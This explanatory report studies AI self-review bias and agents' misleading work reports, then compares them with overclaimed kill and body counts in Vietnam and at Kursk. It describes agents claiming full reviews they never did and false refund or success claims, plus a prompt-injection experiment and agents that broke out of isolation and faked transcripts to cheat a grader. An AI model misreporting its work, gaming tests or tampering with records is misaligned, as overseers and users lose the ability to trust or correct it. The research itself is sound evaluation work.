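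They measured how well the ratings separated working patches from failed ones using *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Each pass mark has its own T and F, and AUROC summarises performance across all possible pass marks.

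When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn setting and 0.89 in the same-turn setting. This means that for a working patch and a failed one picked at random, the chance that GPT-5 rates them in the wrong order is about 1%, 8% and 11%, respectively.

The researchers also tested whether models would approve unsafe code. Using a technique called *prompt injection*, they added comments to the software, disguised as instructions from its maintainers, that requested something dangerous, such as a way of running commands that an attacker could exploit. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the instruction, then asked the same model whether to approve them. In one setting, self-attribution made approval about five times as likely.

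In a simulated office, an AI assistant facing replacement could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of such a disclosure at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common, so random variation alone does not explain the pattern.

### Why wrong work gains the most

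GPT-5's ratings of its failed patches rose more than its ratings of working ones. One likely reason is that the ratings of working patches were already high and had little room to rise. A failed patch also reflects a mistaken idea about the problem, and a model that has just acted on that idea may accept it again when checking the patch.

This unevenness makes the bias hard to correct. If every patch's rating rose by two points, a developer could raise the pass mark by two points to compensate. But when the ratings of bad patches rise more than those of good ones, the two become harder to tell apart, and any new pass mark will let through more failures or reject more successes.

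The models often have the knowledge to find their mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed the same errors in models' own output and in text from someone else. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in the other text. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), adding the word "Wait" after the faulty text reduced that figure by 89.3%.

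Having a model reason more before it gives a verdict is a less dependable remedy. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced undeserved self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues, using a stricter comparison, found that it helped some judges and made others worse. Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the risk of code and found no consistent effect on self-attribution bias.

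### Why telling a model that it is the author does little

Khullar and colleagues found that simply telling a model it wrote a patch usually had little effect on its ratings. In fresh contexts, they told models that a patch was their own or another model's work, or said nothing about its author. A given model's average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. The ratings changed much more when the patch appeared in the conversation as something the model had actually written.

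When the patch is only labeled, it stays in the user's message as something to review. In the other two settings, the patch is part of the model's side of the conversation, and a low rating would contradict what the model has just done. The researchers suggest that training models to behave like coherent agents may make them less likely to contradict themselves, but they haven't identified the mechanism.

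Chae and colleagues found an effect from labels alone. All ten judges gave higher scores to story selections labelled "your own selection" than to ones labelled "another language model", whether or not the label was true. The average difference was about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. This contradicts the other result less than it may seem to, since half a point on a ten-point scale is a similar shift. Labels may also matter more when a judge has little else to go on. Tests can show whether a patch works, but not whether one set of story elements is better than another.

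### Why tests on fixed examples miss the bias

Developers often test a model judge on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models. Such tests can hide self-attribution bias even if they use the same prompts as the finished product. When Khullar and colleagues presented GPT-5's patches to Claude Sonnet 4 as though Claude had written them, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn settings. A developer who saw that result would conclude that the settings were harmless and might choose a pass mark that lets through too many of the model's own failures.

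The bias mostly appeared when a model rated something it had actually produced, so it can't be a general effect of how the prompts were worded. It may depend on the model recognising its own work in some way. But in a set of 200 ready-made scenarios involving phishing emails, fake security warnings and similar hazards, some models rated an action as less risky when it was presented as their own, even though they had not chosen it. The experiments were short, and the bias could be stronger or weaker in an agent that has been working for hours.

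### What a fresh context repairs

The simplest remedy is to copy the work into a new conversation and ask for the review there. This takes a little more computation than a follow-up question, because the model has to process the material again. It removes the effect that Khullar and colleagues measured, since they measured it against a fresh context, but that doesn't establish how much better the review becomes.

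Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. The same model then looked for errors either in a fresh session or in the session that had produced the work. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A fresh review scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, too close to the fresh review's score to show a difference. The experiment may understate the benefit of a fresh session, because the bias is strongest for a model's own mistakes and the model had not made these errors itself. The fresh reviews still found only about 27% of the errors.

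A fresh context doesn't remove self-preference. Ansari and colleagues' judges favoured their own answers even with no record of having written them. A fresh context also doesn't help if the reviewer is given the author's account of the work. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes faulty code that every model reviewer accepted because the author had written, in a code comment and in the description of the change, that it worked as intended. The reviewers rarely ran the code.

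Some models are also poor judges of code in any context. The AUROC of 0.99 in Khullar and colleagues' fresh-context test is exceptionally good, but Kaddour and colleagues' reviewing agents could hardly tell good solutions from bad ones. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten models review correct and incorrect versions of the same software changes. The lenient reviewers, including four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the incorrect versions. GPT-6 Astra and two other GPT models were stricter, but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. For all ten reviewers, T was at most 15 percentage points higher than F. By the formula for the reported success rate, if the real quality of the work improved by ten points, the share that such a reviewer passes would rise by at most 1.5 points.

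## Agents' reports that contradict their own records

The software that runs an AI agent keeps a transcript of the agent's commands and their results. When the work ends, the agent writes a separate report, often for someone who will never open the transcript, and nothing forces the two to agree. An agent may report reading a file that, according to the transcript, it never opened. Poor visibility can't explain such a claim, because the agent had its own record to go by. Leniency doesn't explain it well either, because whether a file was opened is hardly a matter of judgment.

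Misleading reports differ in what contradicts them:

- An *overclaim* is a report of work or completion that the actor's own record contradicts. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 had to check 240 mathematical proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. It had opened one.
- A *false success* is a claim of completion that the final state of the system or the world contradicts. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline's agent that tells a customer it has refunded $686, when the database holds no such refund.
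- An *undisclosed omission* leaves part of the work undone and unmentioned, without any statement that is false in itself. In one of Smyth and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program. This was true, but it had not opened 85 of them and did not say so.

An agent overclaims when its report contradicts its own record, whether or not the task succeeded. The shopping agent that believed a forged confirmation message made a false success claim, but it did not overclaim, because its record agreed with its report. An agent that says it ran tests when it ran none has overclaimed even if its program works. Checking the database would reveal the first agent's false claim, and checking the transcript would reveal the second's.

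### What agents say they have read

In September 2026, Smyth and colleagues published OverclaimBench, a test consisting of five long but feasible reviewing tasks. For each task, the agent must write a one-page brief and describe how it scoped its review. Each task's files contain one to four serious hidden defects.

| Task | Files to review | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
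| Review of an infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1 |
| Decision on whether to release a payments service | 221 | 4 |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Sprint planning from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 |

The defects include a fraud alarm whose response someone has switched off, and a nightly backup that reports success although it has been failing for weeks. The prompts did not pressure the agents to exaggerate, and all the tools worked. All the files for a task fit within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of each of the eight proprietary models. Those eight ran in their makers' command-line programs, and four models with downloadable weights ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

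To measure reading, the researchers listed the lines in each file that appeared in no other file. A file counted as opened if at least one of those lines appeared in tool output returned to the agent. A search that printed a single such line was enough, but a list of file names was not. Reading by subagents (further copies of a model that the agent can start and direct) also counted. This standard is generous, since 17.8% of the runs that opened every file read less than half of the lines.

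A model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the final report from each incomplete review with the list of files the agent had and had not opened. It decided whether the report disclosed the unopened files, did not mention them, or claimed a full review.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | – | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, and said so | 152 | 19.6% | 76.8% |
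| Incomplete, gap not mentioned | 213 | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, claimed a full review | 409 | 52.8% | 58.2% |

The agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs, or 67.9%. In 80.4% of those runs the report was misleading, either because it claimed a full review or because it did not mention the unopened files. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The type of misleading report also varied by model. When the review was incomplete, Grok-4.6's reports usually left out the gap and claimed a full review only 10% of the time, while Claude Fable 5's reports claimed one 74% of the time.

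If a complete review counts as a success, the explicit claims alone give a false-pass rate (F) of 53%. A reader could also infer little from such a claim, because even if all 366 runs that opened every file had claimed a full review, more than half of all such claims would have been false.

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the rate for agents that opened every file. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when all the relevant lines had appeared in their tool results and 1.8% when they had not, so the false claim itself did not cause the misses. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects than those that hid one, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, whose defects were hard to spot. But someone who reads an admission knows there is more to check. In one release check, Claude Opus 5 said it had read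 all 221 files, "not a sample", but it had left 46 unopened, and one of them contained the only defect it missed. In a proof review, the same model reported reading 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named the largest group it had not read.

An agent can open a file and still describe it inaccurately. The researchers gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. When the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form, without mentioning the change, and said it had checked the argument line by line. It seems to have described the proof it expected to find. A measure based on opened files can't detect this kind of error, so OverclaimBench may understate how often reports misdescribe the work.

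### The judge and the choice of tasks

The 67.9% figure for incomplete reviews comes directly from the transcripts, but the 80.4% figure also depends on the model judge. Smyth and colleagues had the judge classify each of the 774 incomplete reviews eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most disagreements were over whether a report had claimed a full review or merely failed to mention the gap. Both count as misleading, so these disagreements don't change the total number of misleading reports.

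This shows that the judge is consistent, but it could have made the same mistake all eight times. The researchers report no comparison with human verdicts. The judge was a Claude model, and it might have favoured the Claude models among those it assessed. Its task was narrower than most judging, since it already had the list of unopened files and only had to interpret the report's statements about them.

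The choice of tasks limits the results more. The researchers developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made them harder on Anthropic's models. They also made the collections of files large and scattered the evidence, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaiming. The rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews, and an agent that has to read only three files would probably do much better.

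### When agents delegate the reading

Subagents could remedy incomplete reading, since several can work through the files at once. Smyth and colleagues tested this with six Claude and GPT models in another 1,200 runs. They told the agent to use subagents for substantial parts of the work in half of the runs and forbade subagents in the rest.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
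| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, out of 600 | 276 | 183 |

Delegating to subagents left fewer reviews incomplete, so the number of misleading reports fell by a third. But when a review was still incomplete, the agents were even less likely to admit it, and the number of admissions dropped from 66 to 12. Delegation did not necessarily make the agents less candid. The reviews that stay incomplete despite subagents are a different set, and their gaps may be smaller and easier to overlook.

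A lead agent may also not know what its subagents skipped, because it usually receives a summary from each one. If a subagent claims to have read everything, the lead agent can pass the claim on in good faith. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, quoted by Smyth and colleagues, acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". If the claim is false, the agents' combined record contradicts it, but the lead agent may never have seen that part of the record. Some lead agents did check. In one release review, Claude Fable 5 used six subagents to read all 221 files and reported that it had then verified every major finding against the source code. Its report included all four planted defects.

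### False success in customer service and personal apps

OverclaimBench compares agents' reports with their transcripts but does not check whether the work was correct. Advani used two existing collections of test runs to compare agents' claims with the final state of the system.

The first, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. A program checks whether the database ends up as it should. Of 9,876 runs by eight recent models, 1,730 failed. Advani searched the agents' closing messages in the failed runs for phrases that claim completion, such as "has been processed", and for phrases that admit failure or hand the customer over to a person. This method classed 616 of the messages as false claims of success, 753 as honest and 361 as ambiguous. A human check of 200 of the clear cases agreed with the method in 91.5% of them.

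False successes made up 36% of the failures but only 6% of all runs, because most runs succeeded. Their share of each model's failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but in these cases it tended to explain why the request should have gone through instead of checking whether it had.

The differences between the three businesses were even larger. False successes made up 45% of failures for the airline and 47% for the shop, but 3% for the telephone company. The telephone company's simulated customer could also check the state of the system, so a false claim would have been easier to catch. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, since only that setting worked this way and it also differed from the others in other respects.

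The second collection, AppWorld, tests agents on tasks in personal apps for email, payments, music and shopping. At the end of a task, the agent can record a status of "success" or "fail" in a database, so its wording doesn't need interpreting. Advani found a false-success rate of 75.8%, meaning that agents recorded "success" in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs. That total includes only failed runs in which the agent recorded a status, and only two of the four agent designs in the collection. Advani left out the other two because they recorded "success" whenever they finished, regardless of the outcome. The models were old ones, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo.

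With this denominator, the false-pass rate (F) is 75.8%, nearly twice the submarine captains' 40%. The two designs recorded 2,014 successes and 454 failures. All 454 reported failures were real, but 1,425 of the reported successes were false, leaving 589 real ones. The true success rate was thus about 24% and the reported rate about 82%, an inflation ratio of 3.4. Another 1,042 runs by the same two designs stopped without recording any status. If all of those count as failures, the false-pass rate drops to about 49%.

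Advani also tested whether five model judges, given several different prompts, could tell false successes from real ones on tau2-bench by reading the record of each run. The best AUROC was 0.64, not far above chance (0.5). The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished the task. A much simpler program that had learned which words and phrases go with false success reached about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When each method could flag a tenth of the runs for human review, the program caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. However, half of the program's flags were false alarms, and it did much worse when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on shop tasks, or the reverse.

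### Reports in everyday programming work

Test results can't show how often people who use agents in their own work receive misleading reports. Three studies draw on such use, but each counts something different. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) sampled agents' work reports and checked them against the records of the work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected complaints from Reddit.

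| Study | What the researchers counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 162 reports with at least one unfaithful claim | 435 sampled reports | 37.2% |
| Tang and colleagues | About 3,640 episodes of inaccurate self-reporting | 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected | 22.6% |
| Mittal and colleagues | 679 accounts of agents misreporting their actions | 6,623 failures described on Reddit | 10.3% |

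The first figure comes closest to a frequency, because Yang and colleagues sampled reports whether or not anyone had complained about them. For their study, which appeared in November 2026, they drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a public collection of programming sessions, and took at most one report from each. One researcher compared every report with the conversation and commands that preceded it, and another verified the result.

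Their definition of "unfaithful" covers claims that go beyond what the records establish and mistaken technical explanations, as well as overclaims. A single unfaithful claim puts a report among the 37.2%, and the reports contained nearly six checkable claims on average. The researchers say the figure describes their sample and does not estimate the rate for the whole collection. Because they selected one report per session, reports from short sessions had a better chance of inclusion than those from long ones. The developers had also chosen to publish their logs, so the sample is weak evidence about work inside companies.

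In a separate analysis, the study's researchers examined 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved, often alongside real progress. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the changes to the wrong place, so the user's request was still unfulfilled. In another, an agent reported that a new fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version. The tests and the health check were real, but they did not establish what the agents reported.

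Sorting out such a claim took a median of three more messages from the user and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time. These cases include only false claims that the user noticed and the agent conceded, so the proportions may not hold for unfaithful claims in general.

Tang and colleagues studied a much larger collection of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, which included SWE-chat. The 22.6% is a share of the episodes in which a developer objected, although it is sometimes quoted next to the number of sessions. In about 3,640 episodes, a developer caught a false report and complained about it in the conversation. That is about 18 episodes for every 100 sessions, though one session could contain several. The count omits cases in which the developer believed the report or quietly corrected the work.

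Inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. The overall rate of objections was falling, so this share could grow even while false reports per session declined, and its growth doesn't show that agents became less truthful. Part of the growth may also have come from sessions in command-line programs becoming more common, since inaccurate reports made up 27% of the objections there, compared with 20% in code editors. Within each type of session, the upward trend was not statistically significant.

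The Reddit study, from October 2026, gives the least information about how often failures occur. To find out what kinds of failure exist, Mittal and colleagues used a language model to search 163,487 posts for failures in delegated work, then sorted the failures into 23 types. They warn that people tend to post about unusual or infuriating experiences. They then showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users, with 14 to 17 people rating each type. How often these users had experienced a type of failure was almost uncorrelated with its share of the Reddit complaints (rank correlation 0.03). Users also rated the more serious types as harder to notice, and they rated agents' misreporting of their actions as both serious and hard to notice. Any count based on complaints will probably miss many cases of misreporting.

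Records of the work can fill some of that gap. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the kinds of error they had found, then had it extract the claims in a report and compare each one with the transcript. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers only asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%. Both results look much better than those of Advani's judges, but the comparison is loose because Advani used older models and asked for one verdict on the whole task, which may have left more room for a confident tone to sway the judges.

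### Measurements by developers and METR

Developers also test for this behaviour and publish some results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. OpenAI had already trained an earlier model to admit failure on impossible tasks, yet the GPT-5.6 models misled the reader in 93.6% of the OverclaimBench reviews they left incomplete.

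Results can vary greatly between tests. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, puts the rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39 of its 53 incomplete runs. These figures are compatible because summarising code and accounting for a long review are different tasks, but the first would be a poor guide to the second. Honesty can also depend on instructions. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is more willing than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that ask it to assert things it knows to be false, though OverclaimBench gave no such instructions.

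METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has likewise reported cases in which agents invented accomplishments or presented them misleadingly, and found that agents cheated more on its hardest tasks. Smyth and colleagues cite these findings, which fit their suspicion that training rewards agents for appearing to finish a task, which takes little effort even when the work itself is long or difficult. They did not test that explanation.

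METR's investigation of a 2026 security incident found evidence that agents had faked parts of their own transcripts, which is a problem for every method that relies on transcripts. OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. Smyth and colleagues recount that the agents expected the grader to inspect their transcripts and tried out ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool use. In those runs, comparing the agent's report with its transcript would have checked one of the agent's own accounts against another.

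## Armed forces that rewarded high counts

The agents in OverclaimBench exaggerated although nobody had pressed them to. Many officers in the Vietnam War faced such pressure, because their superiors judged them by the numbers they reported. When promotions, medals or budgets depend on a count, the people who make it have a reason to choose the higher number when in doubt. Their superiors have little reason to lower the count, because they pass it on as evidence of their own success.

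Suppose a company finds 100 enemy dead after a battle, along with blood trails that may point to others. Its commander adds 20% for these. Battalion headquarters adds 20% for artillery fire whose results nobody could inspect, and brigade headquarters adds another 20% for air strikes. The brigade then reports

100 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 172.8

or about 173 dead. The increase is 73%, not 60%, because each level also enlarges the earlier additions. Yet no level raised the figure it received by more than a fifth, and each could defend its own step. To undo even one of the additions, a more sceptical headquarters would have to cut the figure by a sixth, and then explain why its troops had done worse than its neighbours'.

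### The body count in Vietnam

*The War in Numbers* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge history of the Vietnam War, reports that American commanders placed much of their hope in attrition, which meant inflicting losses faster than the communist side could replace them. They could not measure progress by the cities they captured, so their main evidence was the "body count." Troops counted the dead they found on the battlefield, and their officers reported the totals to Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the American headquarters.

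MACV then added 28 losses for every 100 known dead, to allow for wounded men who would later die or be permanently disabled. By 1967 it was adding 35. This may have been reasonable for real bodies, but it also added losses for false ones. At the 1967 rate, the 173 reported dead in the example above would have become 233 enemy losses, although the company had found 100 bodies.

Low counts hurt an officer's chances of promotion. Some officers included civilians who had died in the crossfire, and others made up a number. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led the American forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, recalled that people would radio him after a battle to ask for his body count. If he said he didn't know, they told him to make one up, and eventually he would say 250 to get rid of them. Junior officers gave similar accounts to the Army's own *Study on Military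 Professionalism* in 1970. As quoted in Wikipedia's *Vietnam War body count controversy*, they described quotas and orders to go out and recount until they had enough.

In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general who had served two tours in Vietnam, sent an anonymous questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held commands there. Jones (2026) reports that 64% completed it and that 61% of those said body counts were "often inflated". That is about 68 of the 111 who replied, or 39% of everyone Kinnard asked. Kinnard later told a newspaper that 61% had called the count "grossly exaggerated", according to *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013). That is stronger than the survey's wording, which concerned how often the counts were too high and not by how much, so the survey can't be used to calculate an inflation ratio.

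The generals' written comments give more detail about motives. One wrote that "many commanders resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief," meaning their removal from command. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes this comment and another from a general who never believed a certain division commander's reports. Kinnard had also overheard a colonel tell a senior general that the enemy was getting harder to find. The general replied that brigade commanders were not getting harder to find. Some respondents may have been blaming rivals, but as a group they had little to gain from saying their own army had filed false reports.

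Not every commander cared about the count. General Frederick Weyand, who led the 25th Infantry Division, told an interviewer quoted by HistoryNet that he didn't know his division's total and "didn't care a hell of a lot".

MACV's total for enemy losses may have been a fair estimate even though body counts were inflated. *The War in Numbers* argues that real deaths that nobody counted at least roughly balanced the false ones. Artillery and bombing killed people in places that troops never inspected, disease killed others, and communist units often carried away their dead. But the counts would still have been a poor way to compare officers, because a commander who made up 250 deaths looked better than one who truthfully reported 50.

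### Trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

Between 1968 and 1972 the US Air Force tried to cut the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads through Laos that supplied the communist forces in South Vietnam. It measured success largely by the number of trucks its aircraft destroyed or damaged. The crews reported these numbers themselves, usually after attacking at night and often over jungle. Most of the claims came from the crews of AC-130 gunships, transport aircraft fitted with guns.

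The gunships' scores brought prestige and money. In *Development of Fixed-Wing Gunships 1962-1972*, Ballard (2020) describes a crew that set a squadron record in January 1971 by claiming to have destroyed 58 trucks on one mission. In March, AC-130 crews claimed to have destroyed or damaged 89% of the 4,515 trucks they attacked. That month Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told President Nixon that he was impressed by the gunships' effectiveness against trucks and that the purchase of six more was under way.

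The claims soon looked too large for the number of trucks available. The table combines figures from Nalty's official history, *The War against Trucks* (2005), and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ho Chi Minh Trail* (2005), which gives the range for imports.

| | Trucks |
|---|---|
| Claimed destroyed or damaged, dry season of 1970–71 | 20,926 |
| Estimated to be operating in southern Laos at any one time | 3,375 |
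| Imported by North Vietnam each year | 4,500–8,000 |

According to a 1971 Senate staff report, the claims for the previous year greatly exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam. General William Momyer, who had commanded the Seventh Air Force, which ran the campaign, later wrote that the claims were at times twice the total inventory.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. One American estimate put the inventory at only 2,400 trucks, which Ballard calls "ridiculously conservative". The North Vietnamese also repaired damaged trucks, so crews could truthfully claim the same truck more than once. Air & Space Forces Magazine concludes that imports and repairs don't validate the claims but do make them more defensible than the critics' ridicule suggested.

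AC-130 crews alone claimed to have destroyed 6,576 trucks in the first three months of 1971, not counting those they damaged. Even at the highest import rate, North Vietnam would have received about 2,000 new trucks in that time. To replace all the losses, it would have had to draw more than 4,500 from its existing stock. Traffic on the trail did not collapse. "The trucks continue to roll however," according to one Air Force message. The claims would be possible only if North Vietnam had a very large reserve, and the Americans did not know how large its stock was.

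On 28 April 1971, a Seventh Air Force conference on the claims concluded that the crews were reporting honestly, but three days later the Seventh Air Force tightened the rules. A truck now counted as destroyed only if there was a secondary explosion, such as from its cargo, or a sustained fire. A direct hit alone counted as damage, but a near miss with a 40-millimetre shell no longer did. One reason was that bags of rice on a truck might absorb most of the blast from such a shell. The Air Force tested the gunships' ammunition at Bien Hoa air base on 12 May, and the results supported the new rules. A crew could therefore have seen a hit correctly but misjudged the damage to the truck.

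Nalty reports that the new criteria removed about 1,500 trucks from the season's total, or around 7%. As with the bomber gunners at Lille, the stricter rules mainly moved claims down a category and still relied on what the crews reported. AC-130 crews videotaped the pictures from their television and infrared equipment as a check, but analysts could confirm no more than half of the reported hits. The unconfirmed hits may still have been real, because fires and explosions tended to blind the cameras.

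Other officials discounted the figures. The Senate staff report said that most of them, including Air Force officers, took off about 30%, while the intelligence agencies cut some pilots' claims by as much as 75%. These discounts would reduce the count of 20,926 trucks to about 14,600 or 5,200. The officials agreed that the claims were too high but had no reliable way to tell by how much. American analysts were still discounting pilots' claims in the 1991 Gulf War.

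The CIA's *Logistics Impact of Interdiction Operations in South Laos* (1970), written for Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, explains the difficulty. The CIA's analysts judged pilots' reports "almost inevitably subject to wide margins of error". Converting the reports into tons of lost supplies required further, sometimes arbitrary, assumptions, and the results disagreed with other intelligence. The analysts estimated "effective" truck losses in the 1969–70 dry season at 24 a day. At that rate, losses over six months would be about 4,400, less than half of the 10,000 trucks that the Air Force reported destroyed or damaged. Some of the gap may be because "effective" losses gave less weight to damaged trucks.

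### More ammunition than supplies

In February 1971 South Vietnamese troops, with American air support, advanced into Laos to destroy supplies along the trail. The operation, called Lam Son 719, ended in a disorderly retreat six weeks later. South Vietnam's Joint General Staff nevertheless told President Nguyen Van Thieu that the operation had destroyed more than 170,000 tons of enemy ammunition.

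By American estimates, a total of about 160,000 tons of supplies, including food and fuel as well as ammunition, had entered Laos from North Vietnam in three dry-season campaigns since 1968. The communist forces had used up or moved on much of it long before the operation began. The estimates were uncertain because the sensors that monitored the trail missed many of its roads. But the real traffic would have had to be several times larger for 170,000 tons of ammunition to be in the area of a single operation.

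The Joint General Staff attributed half of its total to strikes by B-52 bombers. American commands estimated that the operation had destroyed roughly 20,000 tons, which would make the inflation ratio about 8.5. Their estimate can't be treated as verified either, since American aircraft had carried out many of the attacks.

A second figure from Lam Son 719 increased before it reached the public. According to Nalty, the headquarters of General Creighton Abrams, the MACV commander, reported that the operation had cut road traffic south of the town of Tchepone by 20%. President Nixon at first believed the reduction was 50%, then put it at "perhaps 75 percent" in a televised interview on 22 March. It isn't clear how the number grew, but each change made the operation look more successful.

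### Soviet and German claims at Kursk

In *Soviet versus German kill claims at Kursk*, Lawrence compared each side's claims with the other's loss records for the air fighting in the southern part of the Battle of Kursk, in July 1943. Soviet units there seem to have claimed more than eight times as many aircraft as the Germans lost. Between 4 and 18 July, the German VIII Air Corps claimed 658 Soviet aircraft, and the two Soviet air armies that Lawrence compared it with lost the same number.

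The exact match doesn't prove each German claim true. On 5 July the Germans claimed 260 aircraft, 220 in air combat and 40 by anti-aircraft fire, but the Soviets recorded only 187 losses. If the Soviet record is complete, at least 73 of that day's claims were wrong. Because the two-week totals agree, German claims for the other days combined must have been lower than Soviet losses.

Soviet overclaiming already appears in the records of individual regiments. The Dupuy Institute's *The 728th Fighter Regiment on 16 July 1943* describes the worst case among five regiments whose records Lawrence examined. The regiment claimed 13 German aircraft in one day, including five Stuka dive-bombers. One set of German records shows three losses that day and another shows one, and neither includes a Stuka. Some losses might be recorded under the wrong date, so the regiment may have done better than these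 records suggest. But Soviet fighters made 64 claims in total that day, including the regiment's 13.

Regiments reported to divisions, which often reported to a corps, which reported to an air army. The Dupuy Institute concludes that the overclaiming began at the lower levels and was passed upward. In the example of the company and the brigade, each headquarters enlarged the figure. At Kursk the higher headquarters may have added little or nothing, but they did not remove the false claims they received, so the total was still far too high.

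Stricter German confirmation rules could account for some of the difference between the two air forces, but how well a rule works depends on the evidence it requires. Twelve of the regiment's 13 claims named a pilot, and nine named the area where the aircraft fell. Rewards for high scores probably don't explain the whole difference, because both countries celebrated their leading fighter pilots. Soviet pilots also seem to have shot down few aircraft, judging by the German losses on 16 July, and claims are most inflated when success is rare.

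### Telling error, pressure and invention apart

A false claim may be an honest mistake, a doubtful case that someone under pressure counted as a success, or an invention. Enemy loss records rarely show which. The regiment's 13 claims would look the same on paper whether its pilots misjudged what they saw or agreed on a story afterwards.

Officers who knew the campaign disagreed about the truck claims. Colonel William Fairbrother, who commanded a special operations wing, insisted that his crews had destroyed the trucks they claimed, because they counted a truck only if it blew up or burned. The commander of another special operations unit said that forward air controllers, the airmen who directed strikes from light aircraft, were "telling commanders what they want to hear". The test at Bien Hoa supported one explanation, that the counting rule was too generous, but it could not show whether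 a particular crew had really seen a fire.

Pressure is easier to identify when someone recorded the orders. MACV also estimated the enemy's strength, and here a low number looked like success. In 1967 its intelligence officers prepared higher estimates of the communist guerrillas and militias, but its commander, General William Westmoreland, blocked them. A new intelligence chief told his officers that headquarters would not accept a total above the one already in the press. In October MACV raised its figures for guerrillas and support troops but dropped the militias and political workers from the count, so the total fell from 295,840 to 235,852.

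The pressure then spread to the estimates of regular troops. When the communists launched the Tet Offensive at the end of January 1968, MACV put the number of North Vietnamese soldiers in South Vietnam at 55,744. By July it acknowledged that the January figure should have been 93,501. Some underestimation was normal, because analysts needed time to detect new units. But the command looked more successful when body counts were too high and strength estimates too low, and the surviving instructions show that the underestimation was partly deliberate.

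Invented figures can be detected from the numbers alone. MACV reported 112,760 guerrillas and militia members in May 1966 and repeated that figure until October 1967. A force that large could not have stayed exactly the same size through 17 months of war, so the figure cannot have come from regular counting. For most invented body counts, the only evidence of invention is the testimony of officers such as Schwarzkopf.

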